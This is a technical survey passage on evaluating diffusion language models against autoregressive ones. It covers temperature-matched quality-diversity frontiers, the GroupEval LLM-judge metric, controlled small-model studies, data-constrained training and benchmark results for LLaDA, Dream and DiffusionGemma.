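A fair measure can still give an unfair comparison if researchers run each model at only one temperature. In the late 2010s, several groups reported that generative adversarial networks (GANs) wrote better text than ordinary language models. A GAN trains its generator against a second network that tries to tell generated text from human text. *Language GANs Falling Short* (Caccia et al., 2018) pointed out that these comparisons focused on quality and neglected diversity, and that an ordinary model could beat the GANs on quality scores at a lower temperature. When Caccia and colleagues varied the temperature and plotted quality against diversity, the ordinary models outperformed the GANs along the whole curve.

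The problem recurred with diffusion models, as Pynadath, Shi and Zhang showed in *CANDI* (2026). They compared their own model, CANDI, which combines masking with continuous noise, with MDLM and Duo at three sets of temperatures, all between 0.875 and 1. The table gives each temperature with the token entropy at 32 steps in brackets.

| Model | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C |
|---|---|---|---|
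| MDLM | 0.925 (5.46) | 1.0 (5.73) | 0.9 (5.38) |
| Duo | 1.0 (5.58) | 0.9 (5.25) | 1.0 (5.56) |
| CANDI | 0.875 (5.35) | 0.925 (5.55) | 0.95 (5.64) |

The same models ranked differently by perplexity in each setting. In settings A and C, the three entropies are within 0.3 nats of each other, and all are normal for human text. A researcher could choose the winner by reporting only one of these settings, and the comparison would still look careful.

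They propose comparing quality-diversity frontiers. They run each model at many temperatures, plot perplexity against token entropy, and join the points into a curve, then compare models at equal entropy or equal perplexity. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026), by the same team, justifies this with the formula that splits perplexity into entropy and distance from the scoring model. If two generators have the same perplexity, the one with higher entropy must be closer to the scoring model. A model with lower perplexity at every entropy is therefore closer to the scoring model at every entropy.

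The token entropy of human text can be used to decide which part of the curve matters. For human web texts, the median was 5.47 nats, and the middle half lay between 5.37 and 5.55. Duo had the lowest perplexity at about that entropy, while CANDI had the highest entropy at a perplexity of about 17, the level a good autoregressive model reaches on human text. Because curves can cross, comparing frontiers doesn't always identify one best model.

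Across a sweep of temperatures, the frontiers for MDLM, Duo and CANDI after 50,000 training steps nearly matched those after a million. Using more than 128 sampling steps also barely moved the frontiers, so changing the temperature could achieve most of the same effect. Pynadath and colleagues leave open whether small models really stop improving so early or whether perplexity is too crude a measure to capture the improvement.

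The method assumes that ranking models by token entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the entropy of whole texts. The two quantities are very different in size. Human text has a perplexity of 17.1, and $\ln 17.1$ is 2.84 nats per token. If its true entropy were its token entropy of 5.48 nats, its distance from the scorer would be $2.84 - 5.48 = -2.64$, but this distance can't be negative. Token entropy can therefore preserve only the order, which is all Pynadath and colleagues claim. They argue that a lower token entropy forces a lower whole-text entropy, but it only lowers the upper limit on whole-text entropy. The assumption fails for the repeated list, which has a token entropy of 5.93 and a whole-text entropy of zero. It is more plausible among models that work in similar ways, and a frontier is much better than a single point.

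### Two texts can reach the best frontier

Amin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond token entropy. For any two scores that grade one text at a time and are then averaged, a generator that writes only one or two different texts can achieve any optimal trade-off between the two averages.

Suppose only four texts are possible, with the following scores. Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, so lower is better. Higher entropy counts as more diverse.

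| Text | Surprise per token | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Weather report | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| Ferry story | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Recipe | 2.8 | 5.3 |
| Match report | 3.5 | 5.4 |

A generator that writes the weather report, the ferry story, the recipe and the match report equally often has an average surprise of 2.83 and an average entropy of 5.33. A generator that writes the weather report a third of the time and the ferry story two-thirds of the time averages 2.67 and 5.40. The second generator scores better on both measures, with lower surprise and higher entropy, even though it never writes a recipe or a match report.

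The proof represents each text as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. A generator's average scores are a weighted average of these points, so they lie inside or on the boundary of the polygon that the outermost points form. From any position inside the boundary, a small move can improve both scores, so the best trade-offs must lie on the boundary. Each boundary point is on an edge between two corners, and a generator can reach it by mixing the two texts at those corners in the right proportions.

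The argument would hold even if a perfect human critic supplied one of the scores, because the critic would still grade each text separately. The argument doesn't show that any trained model behaves this way. Temperature moves a model along its own curve, and most published models generate far more than two texts. However, a perplexity-entropy frontier cannot distinguish a model with varied output from one with very little variety, so it should be paired with a metric that compares texts with each other.

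### GroupEval

Amin and colleagues use GroupEval, in which a language model reads eight texts from one generator together. The default judge is the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which receives no information about which generator or settings produced the texts.

The judge first marks empty, corrupted or unreadable texts as invalid and gives them zero. It gives every other text 0, 1 or 2 points each for readability, coherence, substance and freedom from degenerate repetition. The quality score is the average total, rescaled from 0 to 10, so a text with one point on each criterion scores 5.

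The judge also sorts the valid texts into groups with the same kind of content. A new topic, purpose or genre makes a new group, but a paraphrase or a change of names doesn't. The diversity score is

$$\text{GED} = 10 \times \frac{V}{n} \times \frac{-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k}{\ln n}$$

where $n$ is the number of texts, $V$ is the number of valid ones and $p_k$ is the share of the valid texts in group $k$.

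In the patterns below, each letter is a group and × is an invalid text. In AAAABBBB, all eight texts are valid and each group has half of them. The entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.69$, a third of the maximum $\ln 8 = 2.08$, so the score is $10 \cdot \frac{1}{3} = 3.33$. In ABCD××××, the four valid texts are all different, so the entropy is $\ln 4 = 1.39$, two thirds of the maximum. Only half of the texts are valid, so the score is again $10 \cdot \frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = 3.33$. A generator that produces only two different texts can score at most 3.33, while eight valid and different texts score 10.

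The equal scores also show why a diversity score should be reported with a quality score. A model that writes four good texts on different subjects and four ruined ones differs from one that keeps repeating two good texts.

### Higher diversity with lower token entropy

Amin and colleagues used GroupEval to compare MDLM's standard sampler with the sharpened one, which combines a temperature of 0.9 with 32-bit random numbers. They evaluated 128 texts per setting. Each arrow in the table shows the change from the standard to the sharpened sampler under the default judge.

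| Steps | Token entropy | Quality | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5.79 → 5.35 | 3.85 → 4.36 | 6.00 → 7.57 |
| 64 | 5.71 → 5.27 | 4.69 → 5.00 | 8.28 → 8.79 |
| 256 | 5.66 → 5.13 | 4.92 → 5.99 | 8.67 → 9.02 |
| 1,024 | 5.63 → 5.01 | 5.15 → 5.47 | 8.07 → 8.75 |

Quality and diversity rose at each of these step counts, while token entropy fell. Stray, senseless words raise token entropy, and the sharpened sampler produces fewer of them. At 16 steps, the share of invalid texts fell from 13.3 to 6.6 per cent. The valid texts were also more diverse, with a group of eight containing the equivalent of 5.7 equally common kinds of content, up from 4.7. At four steps, the quality score fell from 1.66 to 1.53, a difference well within the uncertainty, and more than half of the judgements rated the text invalid with either sampler.

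The quality gains are small for a sample of this size, and under the default judge the 95 per cent interval excludes zero only at 256 steps. The stronger evidence for a gain is that all five judges agree on its direction, and the interval excludes zero in 13 of their 20 comparisons.

The evidence on diversity is weaker. The sharpened texts received lower diversity scores from one of the judges, Google's Gemma, at three of the four step counts. Amin and colleagues give no confidence intervals for diversity because their method of resampling texts artificially lowers the scores.

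### A lead in perplexity without a lead in quality

DiDi-Instruct is a distilled model trained to generate text in few steps. Amin and colleagues compared it with MDLM by measuring the perplexity of 40 texts from each model at each setting. They used both GPT-2 Large and Qwen3-8B-Base so that the result wouldn't depend on one scorer. With both scorers, DiDi-Instruct's texts had lower perplexity in all eight comparisons, by factors of 1.5 to 4.7. Amin and colleagues then evaluated the same texts with the default GroupEval judge.

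| Steps and sampler | DiDi-Instruct's perplexity lead (GPT-2 Large) | Quality, MDLM / DiDi-Instruct | Diversity, MDLM / DiDi-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, standard | 4.6 times | 3.77 / 3.77 | 6.88 / 4.27 |
| 16, sharpened | 2.3 times | 4.34 / 3.16 | 6.61 / 1.96 |
| 64, standard | 3.8 times | 4.30 / 4.09 | 8.02 / 5.27 |
| 64, sharpened | 2.2 times | 4.64 / 4.23 | 9.24 / 7.45 |
| 256, standard | 3.5 times | 5.70 / 4.20 | 8.70 / 6.59 |
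| 256, sharpened | 1.8 times | 5.41 / 4.69 | 9.27 / 6.23 |
| 1,024, standard | 3.3 times | 5.09 / 4.33 | 7.85 / 5.24 |
| 1,024, sharpened | 1.5 times | 5.53 / 4.47 | 9.30 / 7.08 |

DiDi-Instruct never scored higher on quality or diversity. Amin and colleagues noticed that its texts often repeat passages of sensible sentences, which would lower perplexity without lowering token entropy much. They didn't measure this.

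The result doesn't establish that MDLM writes better, because only two of the eight quality differences have intervals that exclude zero and a single judge read the texts. The perplexity lead depends partly on how the scores are averaged. When the researchers scored only the first document in each text and gave each text equal weight, MDLM had the lower perplexity under Qwen in three of the eight comparisons.

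Sharpening DiDi-Instruct's sampler roughly halved its perplexity, but the default judge found no clear gain in quality, and another judge preferred the standard sampler.

Within each model, lower perplexity went with higher judged quality, with correlations between −0.57 and −0.93. When the researchers pooled the two models, the correlation weakened to about −0.2. Perplexity was thus a reasonable guide for choosing one model's settings but a poor one for deciding which of the two models was better. Perplexity matched judged quality more closely across Franca and Tong's twelve trained models, so its usefulness for comparing models depends on which models are compared.

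### How far to trust GroupEval

The judges agree more closely on quality than on diversity. Across ten combinations of sampler and step count, pairwise correlations between three judges' scores were 0.90 to 0.95 for quality and 0.48 to 0.90 for diversity. Amin and colleagues also tested whether a judge can recognise correct solutions to problems with known answers. Using a separate scoring guide and without seeing the answers or tests, gpt-oss-120b scored a correct solution from LLaDA or Dream above an incorrect one 91 per cent of the time on GSM8K and 96 per cent on HumanEval. Because that guide asked directly whether the solution seemed to succeed, the result is weak evidence of how well judges score stories or news reports. Amin and colleagues have not yet fully checked those scores against human readers.

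Groups of eight are also too small to measure a model's full range. A model that could write about only 100 subjects, all equally often, would produce eight different ones, and so get a perfect diversity score, in 75 per cent of groups. One of the judges gave the maximum score to between 66 and 88 per cent of groups from MDLM at 16 or more steps, which leaves little room to distinguish good samplers. GroupEval can catch severe repetition, but a high diversity score doesn't mean that a model covers the range of human writing.

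## Comparisons of small models trained on the same text

If a diffusion model and an autoregressive model differ in size or training data, their texts may differ for that reason and not because of how the models generate text. Small models allow a fairer comparison because researchers have the resources to study several under nearly the same conditions.

### Web text at equal token entropy

In August 2026, Sakurai and colleagues compared one autoregressive model with eight diffusion models, some discrete and some continuous. All nine had the same 179-million-parameter design and were trained for a million steps on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. For each model and number of sampling steps, they generated texts of 1,024 tokens at 15 temperatures between 0.84 and 1.12. They reported perplexity at the temperature where the token entropy of the generated texts was closest to that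 of human text, 5.44 nats.

The table shows three of the nine models. Simplax is the team's own form of uniform diffusion. Between steps, it keeps each position's current token and a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary, so the next update can take other tokens into account. This version was trained for 800,000 steps with ordinary uniform diffusion, then for 200,000 with the new method. The last column gives the time in seconds one graphics processor took to generate 16 texts.

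| Model | Steps | Token entropy | Perplexity, GPT-2 Large | Perplexity, Llama-2 7B | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 1,024 | 5.43 | 22.8 | 16.0 | 8.5 |
| MDLM | 16 | 5.47 | 117.9 | 63.8 | 0.5 |
| MDLM | 128 | 5.46 | 65.4 | 37.3 | 4.4 |
| MDLM | 1,024 | 5.40 | 55.1 | 33.9 | 35.4 |
| Simplax | 16 | 5.42 | 81.5 | 45.2 | 0.8 |
| Simplax | 128 | 5.45 | 56.5 | 31.1 | 6.1 |
| Simplax | 1,024 | 5.42 | 42.8 | 24.4 | 48.4 |

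Simplax had the lowest perplexity of any diffusion model at 1,024 steps, but its perplexity was still 1.9 times the autoregressive model's when measured with GPT-2 Large and 1.5 times when measured with Llama-2. This agrees with Zheng and colleagues' corrected comparison.

Diffusion is faster than autoregressive generation only with few steps. At 16 steps, MDLM was 15 times faster than the autoregressive model, but its perplexity was five times as high. At 128 steps, it took half as long and its perplexity was almost three times as high. At 1,024 steps, it was four times slower. A fair comparison would give both models the same time, which for MDLM means about 250 steps. At 256 steps, its perplexity was 66.9.

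The autoregressive baseline seems to have been treated fairly. Sakurai and colleagues used a model that Deschenaux and Gulcehre (2026) had released with *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows*, rather than training their own. It cached computations for earlier tokens, as any practical system would. The temperature search covered all the models in the comparison, and the baseline's entropy of 5.43 is what such a search should produce. Sakurai and colleagues compiled the diffusion networks but not the autoregressive model, because compiling made it slower.

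The entropy matching is only approximate. MDLM's perplexity stayed between 65 and 69 from 64 to 512 steps, then fell to 55.1 at 1,024 steps, where its entropy was 5.40 instead of 5.46. In Amin and colleagues' temperature sweep, an entropy difference of 0.06 nats corresponds to a perplexity difference of about 18 per cent, which is enough to explain most of the fall, so the extra steps may have helped very little. The autoregressive lead is far too large for an entropy mismatch of this size to explain.

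The ranking among diffusion models is much less certain. Sakurai and colleagues measured a perplexity of 88.2 for Duo at 1,024 steps, far worse than MDLM's. But Deschenaux and Gulcehre, who also compared models at different temperatures using GPT-2 Large, found that Duo generally had the best trade-off between perplexity and entropy. They ignored everything after the first end-of-text marker and averaged perplexity across texts, whereas Sakurai and colleagues pooled the tokens. These differences may explain part of the disagreement.

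No human or AI judge rated the texts in either study, and neither study measured variety from one text to the next.

### The first words of a children's story

*Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Vicentino, 2026) examines how much a model's texts differ from one another. Vicentino trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of TinyStories, with the same batch size, number of steps and hardware. Each model wrote 1,000 samples of 128 tokens.

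Almost all the autoregressive samples (99.8 per cent) began with the same word, "Once", and only 3.3 per cent had a unique five-word opening. By contrast, 93.4 per cent of the diffusion samples had a unique five-word opening, though some contained grammatical faults. The two sets of samples were similarly diverse over whole texts, with a Self-BLEU of 0.341 for the autoregressive model and 0.334 for the diffusion model. The autoregressive samples had the larger share of distinct four-token sequences.

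Vicentino attributes the difference in openings to architecture, but the samplers also differed. The autoregressive model used a temperature of 0.8 and nucleus sampling at 90 per cent. Suppose it gives "Once" a probability of 80 per cent and ten other words 2 per cent each. The temperature raises "Once" to 91 per cent, and nucleus sampling then discards every other word, so the model always opens with "Once" instead of using a different word in one story in five.

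The diffusion sampler had settings that encourage variety. Its temperature started at 1.2 and fell to 0.5, and it penalised tokens that the text already contained. It first filled the positions where the model's predictions were most confident, so it could write the middle of a story before its beginning.

Unusual openings aren't necessarily better either. "Once upon a time" is the typical opening in TinyStories, so a faithful model should use it often. Both diffusion samples that Vicentino prints start in the middle of a scene, and one reaches "Once upon a time" only after several lines of dialogue. Openings like these raise a score for unique openings.

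The autoregressive model's loss on held-out stories was lowest at step 14,000 and had risen by 2 per cent by step 20,000, a sign of mild overfitting. The diffusion model was still improving when training ended, so its grammatical faults may be partly due to unfinished training. The diffusion model also had 32 per cent more parameters, and each model was trained only once.

The experiment therefore shows that two particular set-ups produced very different openings on one narrow collection of stories. The difference could come from the kind of model, the sampler, or both. When Zhang and colleagues sampled their eight small models in the same way, the models' n-gram entropy did not differ significantly.

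### A continuous model against the discrete ones

In May 2026, Yang and colleagues compared their continuous model RePlaid with MDLM, Duo and three other continuous models (FLM, LangFlow and ELF). The comparison is a useful check on how much the type of diffusion matters. All the models had about 0.1 billion parameters and were trained for a million steps, and each generated 5,120 texts of 1,024 tokens.

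With no temperature setting, RePlaid without self-conditioning scored higher than Duo on MAUVE at every step count. FLM and ELF scored far below the other models on MAUVE, although their generative perplexity matched or beat Duo's at high step counts. Their low entropy explains why the two metrics disagree.

Self-conditioning caused a milder loss of variety. As the number of steps rose from 64 to 1,024, the token entropy of RePlaid with self-conditioning fell from 5.50 to 5.21 nats and its MAUVE score fell from 0.88 to 0.85.

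The team then varied the temperature of every model. At equal entropy, RePlaid did about as well as the discrete models and better than the earlier continuous ones. Even at their best temperatures, MDLM and Duo did no better than RePlaid without self-conditioning. Continuous diffusion can therefore compete with discrete diffusion at this size. These tests on generated web text didn't include an autoregressive model, so they can't show whether RePlaid closes the gap that Sakurai and colleagues measured.

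### Maths programs and Sudoku

Yang and colleagues' maths test includes an autoregressive model alongside the diffusion models. All the models were trained on TinyGSM, which contains 11.8 million synthetic word problems with solutions written as Python programs. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved in one attempt. The diffusion models used 1,024 steps.

| Model | Temperature 1 | Best sampler setting |
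|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 52.9 | 64.4 |
| MDLM | 17.0 | 40.3 |
| Duo | 18.6 | 37.2 |
| RePlaid | 17.1 | 42.5 |
| RePlaid with self-conditioning | 39.1 | 49.1 |

Changing the sampler more than doubled MDLM's score. Its best result came from a rule that first fills the position where the top token leads the runner-up by the widest margin. Lowering the temperature alone gave a score of 35.6 per cent. At its best, MDLM still scored 24 points below the autoregressive model.

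The test has 1,319 problems, so a score near 40 per cent has an uncertainty of about 2.6 points either way, and the small differences between diffusion models mean little. The researchers also chose the best setting by its score on this same test, which inflates every model's score. The autoregressive lead is too large for either the uncertainty or the choice of settings to explain.

Deschenaux and Gulcehre, who built the benchmark set-up, name Python's left-to-right structure as a likely cause of this gap. A program runs its lines in order, and later lines use earlier results.

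Sudoku has the opposite structure because its rules link cells across the whole grid. A model that writes the cells in a fixed order therefore has to work out much of the solution before it fills the first blank. Sakurai and colleagues trained models on 48,000 puzzles with 30 clues in the 81 cells, and tested them on puzzles with more and fewer clues.

| Model | 40 clues | 30 clues | 20 clues | Valid grids with no clues |
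|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 16.4% | 0.7% | 0% | 8.5% |
| MDLM | 98.1% | 47.1% | 2.5% | 22.0% |
| Simplax | 98.4% | 61.7% | 8.4% | 95.3% |

Diffusion's lead over autoregression here is larger than its deficit in maths. Neither result is much evidence of how the two would compare on stories or news reports, which have both a natural reading order and links between distant passages.

### What likelihood on human text can and can't show

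Perplexity on held-out human text does not depend on the sampler. On OpenWebText, it is about 17.5 for the autoregressive model, 22.1 for RePlaid with self-conditioning, about 23 for MDLM, and 25.2 for Duo.

The autoregressive perplexity is exact, but the others are upper bounds. Suppose a masked model can write a two-token text in either order, and gives it a probability of 4 per cent in one order and 1 per cent in the other. A sampler that picks the order at random writes this text 2.5 per cent of the time, which gives a perplexity of 6.3. The bound averages the log probabilities of the two orders instead of the probabilities, which gives 7.1. With a perfect denoiser, both orders would have the same probability and the bound would be exact.

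Part of the gap between 17.5 and 22.1 may therefore come from a loose bound. Yang and colleagues trained models of many sizes on fresh text and found that, to reach the same held-out loss as an autoregressive model, MDLM needed 14 times as much computation, RePlaid 20 times and Duo 22 times. These figures also overstate the diffusion models' disadvantage if the bounds are loose.

Even an exact likelihood wouldn't establish that the generated text is good. It describes what the network has learned, while a user sees what a particular sampler makes of it. Sakurai and colleagues ran the same uniform diffusion network with two samplers, its own and Simplax's. At 16 steps, the perplexity of the generated text was 186.0 with its own sampler and 82.8 with Simplax's. At 1,024 steps the order reversed, with 59.2 for its own sampler and 217.8 for Simplax's. The network's held-out score can't distinguish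 these cases, because the network is the same in all of them. (The entropies were close to 5.44, apart from 5.53 in the first case.)

Models can also rank differently by their bounds than by the perplexity of their generated texts. LangFlow's bound is 32.2, far worse than MDLM's. But in Sakurai and colleagues' tests at 128 steps, LangFlow's texts had lower perplexity under Llama-2 than MDLM's (30.0 against 37.3), at nearly equal entropy.

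### When training text runs short

In the usual compute comparisons, models train on each piece of text once. Diffusion looks better when text is scarce and the model has to train on it repeatedly. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 masked diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25, 50 or 100 million different tokens, for up to 800 passes. The largest had 2.5 billion parameters.

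The autoregressive models did better at first, but then began to memorise the text and their held-out loss rose. The diffusion models kept improving and overtook them. With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive result came after 50 passes through the text and the best diffusion result after 500. The loss reported for a diffusion model is an upper bound, while the autoregressive loss is exact, so a diffusion model with the lower reported loss must have the lower true loss. The best diffusion models also did better on a range of language tasks.

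The team estimated how much fresh text the repeated passes are worth. For $U$ different tokens and $E$ passes, the formula is

$$D' = U + U R\left(1 - e^{-(E-1)/R}\right)$$

where $D'$ is the equivalent amount of fresh text and $R$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. An earlier study had put $R$ at about 15 for autoregressive models, and Prabhudesai and colleagues put it at about 500 for diffusion models. By this formula, 100 passes over 100 million tokens are worth about 1.6 billion fresh tokens to an autoregressive model and 9.1 billion to a diffusion model.

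*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports the same pattern in larger models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, after 96 passes over a billion tokens. The smallest diffusion model outperformed the autoregressive models of every size. The paper attributes this to the number of different prediction tasks each text provides. A text of $L$ tokens gives an autoregressive model $L$ beginnings to continue, but it can be masked in $2^L$ ways, so a diffusion model almost never sees the same task twice.

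If diffusion models benefit from varied exercises, autoregressive models should benefit from them too. Prabhudesai and colleagues added artificial variation to autoregressive training and concluded that the diffusion advantage comes from seeing tokens in many orders. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the advantage to token dropout, the random removal of input tokens during training. In its experiments, autoregressive models matched or outperformed diffusion models when training included dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to discourage memorising.

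This reply weakens the case for generating text with diffusion, but not the evidence that masked training resists overfitting. The original comparison used weight decay, with settings from earlier work on autoregressive models, so the baseline wasn't set up carelessly. However, later work showed that it could have had more protection against repetition.

A single network can also be trained with both objectives. *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) recommends using masked diffusion for about 1/64 of training when a model trains on its text 16 times or fewer. The resulting model was no worse at left-to-right prediction, and it was better at using context on both sides than a model trained only by masked diffusion. With more repetition, results were more sensitive to the balance between the two objectives. More than 32 autoregressive passes over the text led to overfitting, and fewer than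 8 left the model undertrained.

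## Comparisons of large models on benchmarks

Developers rarely train a large diffusion model and a large autoregressive one on the same text, so comparisons of large models are much less controlled than those of small ones. The diffusion models score lower on most published benchmarks, but they generate text faster when serving one user at a time. DiffusionGemma allows the cleanest comparison because the same weights can be used to generate text either by diffusion or from left to right.

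### LLaDA and Dream

LLaDA-8B's developers trained it from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens and reported in 2025 that it was competitive with LLaMA3 8B, Meta's autoregressive model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of diffusion. According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), LLaDA's developers also found that it improved with scale about as well as autoregressive models do. Dream-7B, also from 2025, started from the weights of Qwen2.5 7B, an autoregressive model, and was trained on only 580 billion more tokens.

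*Diffusion Language Models: An Experimental Analysis* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) tested both models and several others with one evaluation toolkit. The table gives each model's score at its best setting. Scores are percentages except for translation, which uses chrF, a measure of the overlap in short character sequences between a translation and a human one.

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU (knowledge) | Sudoku | English–German translation |
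|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (autoregressive) | 87.4 | 63.4 | 64.8 | 74.8 | 8.0 | 58.2 |
| Dream | 77.8 | 57.9 | 57.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 45.6 |
| LLaDA | 65.4 | 33.5 | 40.6 | 65.8 | 46.0 | 51.3 |
| LLaDA 1.5 | 82.4 | 50.0 | 42.4 | 64.1 | 28.0 | 54.9 |
| Fast-dLLM v2 | 83.4 | 69.5 | 49.0 | 68.0 | 1.0 | 43.6 |

Qwen3-8B beat every diffusion model on four of the six tests. Fast-dLLM v2 outscored Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, but this is weak evidence of an advantage because the smaller Qwen3-4B outscored both, with 72.0. Choosing the best setting by its score favors the diffusion models, which have more settings to choose from. However, Qwen3-8B is newer than the Qwen2.5 weights that Dream and Fast-dLLM v2 started from, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

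Starting from autoregressive weights helps a diffusion model a great deal. Dream beat LLaDA on every test except translation, with a quarter as many tokens of diffusion training, because it started from Qwen2.5's weights and kept most of what that model had learned. Dream's scores therefore show how well an autoregressive model keeps its abilities when converted to diffusion, and LLaDA's are better evidence of what diffusion training can do alone.

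Sudoku is the exception to Qwen's lead, as it was for small models. Dream and LLaDA can fill the whole grid in any order. Fast-dLLM v2 writes in blocks from left to right and solved almost no puzzles, even though it started from the same family of weights as Dream. When Bertolani and colleagues varied block length from 8 to 128 tokens on the other generation tasks, with one step per token, scores hardly changed except on MBPP.

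The number of steps mattered more. With a fixed length of 1,024 tokens, LLaDA and Dream did badly on maths and programming with few steps, and kept improving as the steps increased. When text was generated in blocks, the programming scores of LLaDA and LLaDA 1.5 rose almost in proportion to the number of steps, up to one step per token. The gains on GSM8K slowed after one step for every four tokens. Steps take a lot of computation, however. Bertolani and colleagues found that, to generate GSM8K answers, LLaDA used about 1,300 times as many arithmetic operations as Qwen3-8B, and Fast-dLLM v2 used about 1.7 times as many as Qwen3-8B.

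Results for the same model also differ widely between research groups. LLaDA scored 65.4 per cent on GSM8K in one set of tests, 78.6 in Ni and colleagues' tests and 80.9 in Amin and colleagues'. The groups used different prompts, problem sets and samplers. The spread of more than 15 points is larger than most of the differences between models in the table, so small differences between scores from separate papers don't reliably show which model is better.

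### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only some of its specialised sub-networks. It has 25.2 billion parameters and uses about 3.8 billion per token. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, converting Gemma 4 26B A4B into DiffusionGemma took fewer than 10 per cent of the tokens used to train the original.

In the first stage of the conversion, the network learned to restore blocks of 256 tokens in which some of the originals had been replaced with random tokens. The second stage combined reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with distillation, which taught the model to reach equally good answers in fewer steps. This stage raised the average score across a science test and a programming test by 10 points and increased output from about 5 tokens per network run to nearly 20.

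Each block of 256 tokens goes through the following procedure:

1. Fill the block with random tokens.
2. Run the network, divide its scores by the temperature, and draw a token for every position.
3. Accept the drawn tokens in order of certainty, from the lowest prediction entropy upwards, until their combined entropy exceeds 0.1 nats.
4. Put new random tokens in all the other positions, and return to step 2.
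5. Stop after 48 rounds, or as soon as the average entropy is at most 0.005 nats and the most likely tokens are the same as in the round before. Output the most likely token at each position.

A single choice between two words with odds of 98 to 2 uses up nearly all of the entropy limit, so most of the tokens accepted in one round are close to certain. Each round must accept at least one token, however, so the sampler eventually settles even open choices by a random draw. Because it selects positions by entropy, it avoids the bias of low-confidence remasking. A later round can revoke an acceptance, as *Blurring the Block Boundaries* (2026) points out.

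The recommended temperature falls linearly from 0.8 in the first round towards 0.4 in the last, but the average block stops after about 12 rounds, when it is still 0.71. At that temperature, odds of 90 to 10 become about 96 to 4. This sharpens the distribution much less than the greedy decoding that LLaDA and Dream use by default, and repeated runs give different answers. The second training stage sharpened the text further by steadily lowering the entropy of the network's own predictions.

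Low entropy can also signal failure. Before the second stage, the model often fell into loops when it had only 48 rounds. The loops made the entropy collapse, so the stopping rule ended the block early, as it would if the model had settled on a good answer. Google reports that the finished model still occasionally stutters, repeating a word such as "the".

### The same weights, written two ways

Google tested DiffusionGemma generating text by diffusion and generating it from left to right in the original Gemma 4 architecture, and compared both sets of results with Gemma 4's. The table shows results in thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The last row averages all 19 of Google's tests that are scored from 0 to 100, ten of which are not in the table.

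| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, by diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition maths) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 94.5 | 98.2 | 98.8 |
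| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 77.6 | 78.8 | 82.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 97.4 | 97.2 | 98.7 |
| Tau2 Retail (customer service with tools) | 71.5 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| Average of 19 tests | 72.8 | 77.4 | 81.6 |

DiffusionGemma scored below Gemma 4 on all of these tests when it generated text by diffusion. The gap was smallest on easy tests such as GSM8K, where both models score near the maximum, and largest on hard reasoning and tasks that use tools.

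With thinking mode, the average loss was 8.8 points. Generating text from left to right with the same weights recovered 4.6 of them, so the other 4.2 come from the conversion's changes to the weights. Without thinking mode, the total loss was also 8.8 points, but left-to-right generation recovered only 2.3. The generation method thus seems to lower scores more when the model has to reason at length.

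This is the best available evidence on the effect of diffusion at this size, because the network, its training and the test set-up are the same in both columns. If anything, the comparison should favour diffusion, since the second training stage optimised the model for its diffusion sampler. However, the answers differ in length. On the seven tests for which Google reports length, left-to-right answers averaged 5,184 tokens, diffusion answers 4,001 and Gemma 4's answers 7,207. Longer reasoning usually helps on hard problems, so part of the gap may come from diffusion's shorter answers.

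More steps would probably not close the gap. With early stopping and temperature changes turned off, the finished model's scores rose steadily up to 48 steps and only slightly beyond that. Before the second training stage, the model kept improving up to 192 steps, so the early plateau comes from training for speed. Google's team also attributes the gap to the short first stage, the lack of diffusion training from scratch, and a design and data mixture chosen for an autoregressive model. The benchmark results can't show how much each contributed.

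DiffusionGemma is less accurate than Gemma 4 but writes much faster. One run of its network on 256 positions takes about 3.2 times as long as Gemma 4 needs to produce one token, but yields about 20 tokens. On one H100 GPU serving one request, DiffusionGemma wrote about 1,480 tokens per second. Gemma 4 wrote 204, or 303 with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes several tokens and the large one checks them together. O'Donoghue and Flennerhag advertised a speedup of up to four times. The advantage shrinks as a server handles more requests at once, and in Google's measurements Gemma 4 has the higher total output from around 32 simultaneous requests.

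### LLaDA 2.1 and Mercury 2

The LLaDA models reached 100 billion parameters with LLaDA 2.0 in December 2025. Its successor, LLaDA 2.1 Flash, is the same size and uses about 5 billion parameters per token. Google tested LLaDA 2.1 Flash in its faster setting. It scored higher than DiffusionGemma on AIME 2026 (80.0 per cent), but lower than DiffusionGemma on GPQA Diamond (68.7) and far lower on LiveCodeBench (39.4).

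Two of LLaDA 2.1 Flash's other scores look wrong. It solved only 45.0 per cent of GSM8K and 6.8 per cent of MGSM, a set of school maths problems in several languages. The model solved four fifths of the problems in a maths competition, so it can surely do school maths, and the likely cause of the low scores is the answer format or the test set-up. Its developers' own scores of 66.7 on GPQA Diamond and 44.1 on LiveCodeBench are much closer to Google's.

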